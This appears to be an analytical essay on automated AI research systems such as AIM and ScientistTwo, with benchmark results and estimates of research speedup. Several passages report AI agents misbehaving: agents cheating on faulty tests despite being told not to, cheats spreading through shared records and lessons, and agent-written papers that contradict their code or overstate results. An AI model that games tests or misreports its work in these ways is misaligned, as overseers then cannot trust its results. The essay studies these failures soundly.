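*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate checked by people. The researchers had three coding agents write 117 papers, 39 each, on 13 computer science topics. One automated reviewer saw only the papers. The three agents also reviewed them, with access to the code and logs. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper with its files.

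| Agent | Review score, paper only (0–10) | Change when reviewers saw the code | Experiments departed from the plan | Paper disagreed with code or results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | −0.85 | 17.9% | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | −0.42 | 20.5% | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | −0.86 | 33.3% | 77% |

When an automated reviewer saw only the papers, Claude Code scored about 5.42, the average for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. The scores of all three agents fell when reviewers could inspect the code, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue. Part of the fall may come from the change of reviewer, since a separate system reviewed the papers alone. The human inspection is stronger evidence, because checking a reported number against the results file takes little judgment.

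Codex's papers rarely contradicted their code or results, but a fifth of its projects departed from their plans. An agent can therefore report its work honestly without having followed its plan. A check like ScientistOne's would pass many of the papers from those projects, though a check like AIM's might flag them.

Across all three agents, 23.9% of projects departed from the plan. At that rate, an AIM run with 25 branches would have about six mismatches. AIM's rate could be quite different, because Zhang and colleagues also counted omissions, such as a planned comparison that the agent never ran, and because AIM's ideas are much shorter than a plan for a whole paper. But the problem is common enough to justify an auditor.

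### Could cheating spread between branches?

AIM passes lessons from one round to the next, so a bad result can affect more than its own branch. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on a related danger, with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The rules required them to report such problems and forbade cheating.

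In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier programs, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted by the system also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line to report that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting cheats from the start didn't stop later agents from cheating either. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the programs, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, since the cheating rate among agents that had seen no cheat ranged from almost zero to 44%, depending on the instructions.

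AIM differs from these teams in ways that should help. Its solvers never see one another's programs, and it keeps rejected results out of its lessons. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading, but did test giving a new agent only written notes. Among agents that went on to a second problem themselves, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

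That is encouraging for AIM, but the notes were about a different problem, whereas AIM's lessons are about the task the next solvers will work on. Expand turns those lessons into ideas that specify what a solver should build. If the auditor misses a cheat, the cheating program will probably have a high score, and AIM will treat it as a success worth refining. The next solver might then repeat the cheat without having seen that program, because the cheat is part of the idea it was given.

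The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. AIM also reuses whatever passes its checks, so a cheat that the auditor misses could spread in the same way.

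A cheat might influence later ideas even if it is caught. The published Expand prompt has no instruction to exclude rejected results from what the model reads about the round. The actual system may filter them before this step. If it doesn't, the model could see that a rejected approach had scored very well and propose something similar.

Vaid didn't test Gemini, so it is hard to say how likely any of this is with that model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the models tested behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. AutoLab's tasks can also be solved honestly, so a solver has less reason to cheat than an agent facing a test that no correct program can pass.

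## Does better search on scored tasks speed up AI research?

A system like AIM improves only what someone has already found a way to score, even if every program tests its idea and gets a valid score. How much this speeds up AI research depends on how much of the research consists of scored tasks and how long the rest takes.

### Why it might

Training a large language model repeats a few operations, such as attention and matrix multiplication, an enormous number of times. A faster program for one of them saves computing time in every later run, and a laboratory can use that time for more experiments.

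Google has reported a saving of this kind. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication program used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so these models helped speed up the training of their successors.

The two percentages differ because the program was only a small part of the whole. If an operation takes up a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes

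$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

times as fast. AlphaEvolve's figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of the training time. Doubling the speed of an operation that takes up 30% would make the whole job about 18% faster, and no improvement to that operation could make the job more than 43% faster. Small savings can still be worth a lot: 1% of a $100 million training run is $1 million.

Better training recipes save computing time too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models without internet access work on a version that counts training steps. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, or 21% fewer. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, but combining known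 methods well also makes training faster.

AIM searches for improvements like these without a person making decisions during the run. An engineer could start searches on 20 slow programs in the evening and read the results the next day. Most laboratories have many programs that nobody has had time to optimize, so AIM could help even if a good engineer would do better on any single program.

### ScientistTwo: starting from published results

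AutoLab's starting programs are deliberately poor, so a fast program from AIM may contain nothing new to experts. A related system, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), starts from the best published method instead. It came out of Google Cloud AI Research in the same month as AIM, and three of AIM's ten authors worked on both.

Nam and colleagues took 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. ScientistTwo received each problem with the published code and worked through these steps:

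1. It lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ideas to fix them, sorted by how novel they seem.
2. It reproduces the published method on part of the benchmark and tests the most novel ideas there. A critic, which is also a language model, drops the poor ideas and sends promising ones back for tuning.
3. Ideas that beat the reproduced method go on to the full benchmark, where the critic compares them with the original published result.
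4. It writes new ideas based on the successes and failures. Each round also includes a few of the original ideas that it hasn't tested yet.
5. It takes the best idea, removes one component at a time to see what each contributes, and tries to improve the method.
6. It writes a paper, gets an AI review, runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and revises. A final reviewer can send the project back for a better method.

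Unlike AIM, ScientistTwo explores by a fixed rule in which untested ideas always enter in order of novelty. It used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the models AIM used.

To win on a problem, ScientistTwo had to find at least one idea that the critic judged better than the published method on the full benchmark, and finish a paper about it. It won on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average.

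Relative gains also depend on what a benchmark measures. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% is a gain of about 1% if the benchmark measures accuracy, but 50% if it measures the error rate, which falls from 2% to 1%. This makes the count of 86 wins easier to interpret than the average gain. Some of the smaller wins may be partly luck, because ScientistTwo picks its best idea by comparing several on the same benchmark.

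The table shows the results by conference. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, are from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that was not used in developing ScientistTwo. The average gain for ICML is calculated from the other figures.

| Source of the problems | Problems improved | Average gain | Rating of the human papers | Rating of ScientistTwo's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 4 of 5 | 3.8% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
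| NeurIPS 2025 | 33 of 38 | 13.9% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026, highlighted papers | 49 of 64 | about 35% | 6.1 | 5.7 |

ScientistTwo's papers rated about as high as ordinary accepted papers but lower than the highlighted ones. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say future work should go beyond "local algorithmic refinements" toward new theory.

The Stanford reviewer would have accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers. A second AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, would have accepted 92%, but ScientistTwo uses ScholarPeer to improve its drafts. On the ICML problems, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 73.5% to 69.4%. That fall is only two papers, but we would expect it if the later revisions mainly addressed ScholarPeer's particular criticisms.

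Nine experienced researchers also compared 33 of the papers with accepted human papers, on a scale where 3 means equally good. ScientistTwo's papers averaged 3.0 overall, 2.9 for their methods and 3.5 for the breadth of their experiments. This is better evidence than the AI reviews, though it comes from a small group recruited by the developers.

Nam and colleagues then applied the ScientistOne team's checks, and all 49 ICML papers passed. The scores were reproducible, the references were real, and the descriptions matched the code. Only 38 of the descriptions had matched before an agent corrected the papers. The agent rewrote the other 11 to match the code, much as AIM's auditor rewrites ideas. The papers therefore describe their programs accurately, but the programs may not have tested the original hypotheses.

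In one experiment, ScientistTwo improved a method for splitting text into tokens by 10.9%, then improved its own result by 9.6%, and then improved that result by 8.2%. The gains built on each other, though each was smaller than the last, and the experiment covered only one problem.

A project took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most of the evidence comes from ScientistTwo's developers and that there was no public release for others to test. Even so, the 86 improvements on published methods show that search can go beyond the results that human researchers have published, at least where the data and the measure of success already exist.

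### What a fixed score leaves out

AIM's tasks have a fixed score, a weak starting program and a better solution that a person has already written. ScientistTwo's problems also have a fixed score but lack the other two advantages. In both cases, people had already decided which question was worth asking and how to measure the answer.

Those decisions can be the hardest part. AutoLab's data-selection task scores how well a small language model follows instructions. A set of examples could raise that score while making the model worse at mathematics, and AIM would still record a success. A researcher would have to notice the problem and decide whether it mattered.

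A good score on a small model may also not carry over to a large one. Xu and colleagues kept some training tasks small so that an agent could try several versions within the time limit. A laboratory would have to test a promising recipe at larger scales before using it, and those tests take far more compute than the search.

*Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a physics paper about an automated research system, calls the missing ability "scientific taste". This means judging which conjecture deserves sustained computing and what evidence would change the scientific picture. The paper argues that people should remain responsible for these judgments.

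The formula for faster programs also gives a rough estimate of the speedup for research as a whole. Suppose a system makes scored search ten times as fast. If scored search takes up 20% of research time, research becomes 1.22 times as fast. If it takes up 60%, research becomes 2.17 times as fast. Much of the disagreement about systems like AIM is about how large this share is, and nobody has measured it well.

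Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has made a first attempt at listing the work involved. It lists more than 60 tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A laboratory could use a list like this to estimate $f$ by recording how long its staff spend on each task.

The share $f$ could also rise if search requires fewer resources, because laboratories would have a reason to turn more of their questions into scored tasks. A team that now argues about which of two training methods is better could write an evaluation and have a system search for a third. Estimates of $f$ from current work may therefore be too low for the future, although someone would still have to write good evaluations.

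### Tests closer to open research

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is closer to research than AutoLab is, because it tests agents on the whole cycle of proposing an idea, running experiments and responding to the results. The agents worked for long periods in real research code and occasionally produced strong results, which the researchers describe as a sign of "nascent but genuine research capability". But ResearchGym includes only machine-learning tasks and, like AutoLab, only ones that a program can score. The researchers left out questions that need an expert's judgement because expert checking is hard to do at scale.

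Epoch AI's InnovationEval also uses a score, but it requires agents to develop a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen. SDPO is a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars.

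GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If SDPO raised a model's score from 40 to 60, for example, the agents' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4, respectively. The agents' reports also overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't match SDPO, even though they already had information about it.

This is a much worse result than ScientistTwo's 86 wins, but SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose an invention that had worked, and most human research projects don't produce one that does. The test also covers only one invention so far. Fable 5's 2% may understate its ability, because Anthropic limited what the model can do in frontier AI research.

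Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention that limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They ran the most open test of the three, giving agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers control separately. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data. The agents had no fixed score to improve and had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

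Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to Claude Opus 4.8, and credits for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for a conference. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results, and moved on to less ambitious ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls.

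AIM might help with some of these failures. It keeps untested ideas in its pool and has to consider other directions in every round, so an agent run by AIM could not have settled on one approach after five hours and ignored the rest. But AIM uses scores to decide which directions look promising, and these projects had no scores.

An AI reviewer's rating could replace a score, but Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest caution. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing their basic approach. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other AI reviewers were much more critical. The same reviewer would have accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, so that figure probably overstates their quality.

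Kirgis and colleagues' agents and ScientistTwo both used Claude Opus 4.8 for coding, but human reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers and judged ScientistTwo's equal to accepted ones. One likely reason is that ScientistTwo started with data, working code and a result to beat. Its many stages of checking may also have helped, and the two sets of papers had different reviewers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

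Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and found most of the same problems. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in about two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

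Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving scores on well-defined measures, agents could greatly speed up development and still fail tests like theirs.

### What laboratories report about their own pace

Google DeepMind has set two warning thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates machine-learning research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached.

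Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, described a larger role for AI in an interview published in November 2026. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next models.

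Both statements may be true, because AI could be contributing a lot to progress and still fall short of the thresholds. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measurement.

Neither statement is evidence about AIM. Choi and colleagues report only benchmark results, and no source on AIM says that Google uses it to develop its own models. Google Cloud AI Research, which built AIM, is also separate from Google DeepMind.

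The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

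The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

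In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the assessment as a sign that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet this threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

METR's finding makes it more plausible that AI can speed up a whole laboratory, even though agents do badly at open-ended research. But the finding covers every kind of AI assistance, including ordinary help with coding, so it can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from automated search. Most of its evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where faster progress would appear first.

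### What evidence would decide the matter

A useful experiment would run AIM on programs that experts have already optimized until no better version is known, such as the attention programs that laboratories use every day. If AIM made several of them 5% faster, the gains would be new and immediately useful. If it only matched them, its AutoLab scores would mainly show that it can rediscover known techniques. An experiment on training recipes would also have to test whether the winning recipe still helps on a model 10 or 100 times as large.

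A laboratory could measure the savings directly. It could list 40 programs that need to be faster, choose 20 at random for AIM, and leave the other 20 to its engineers and their usual coding agents. For each program, it would record the staff hours, the computing time used in the search, and the computing time saved over the following months. If a program uses $G$ hours of computing, AIM saves a share $s$ of it, and the search costs $C$ hours, the net saving is

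$$sG-C$$

A 1,000-hour search that finds a 1% saving would save 10,000 hours on a program that uses a million hours, ten times what the search used. On a program that uses 50,000 hours, it would save only 500, for a net loss of 500 hours.

To measure whether AIM speeds up research, and doesn't only save computing time, a laboratory would have to give it to some teams and not to others, then count how many of each team's findings ended up in a released model.
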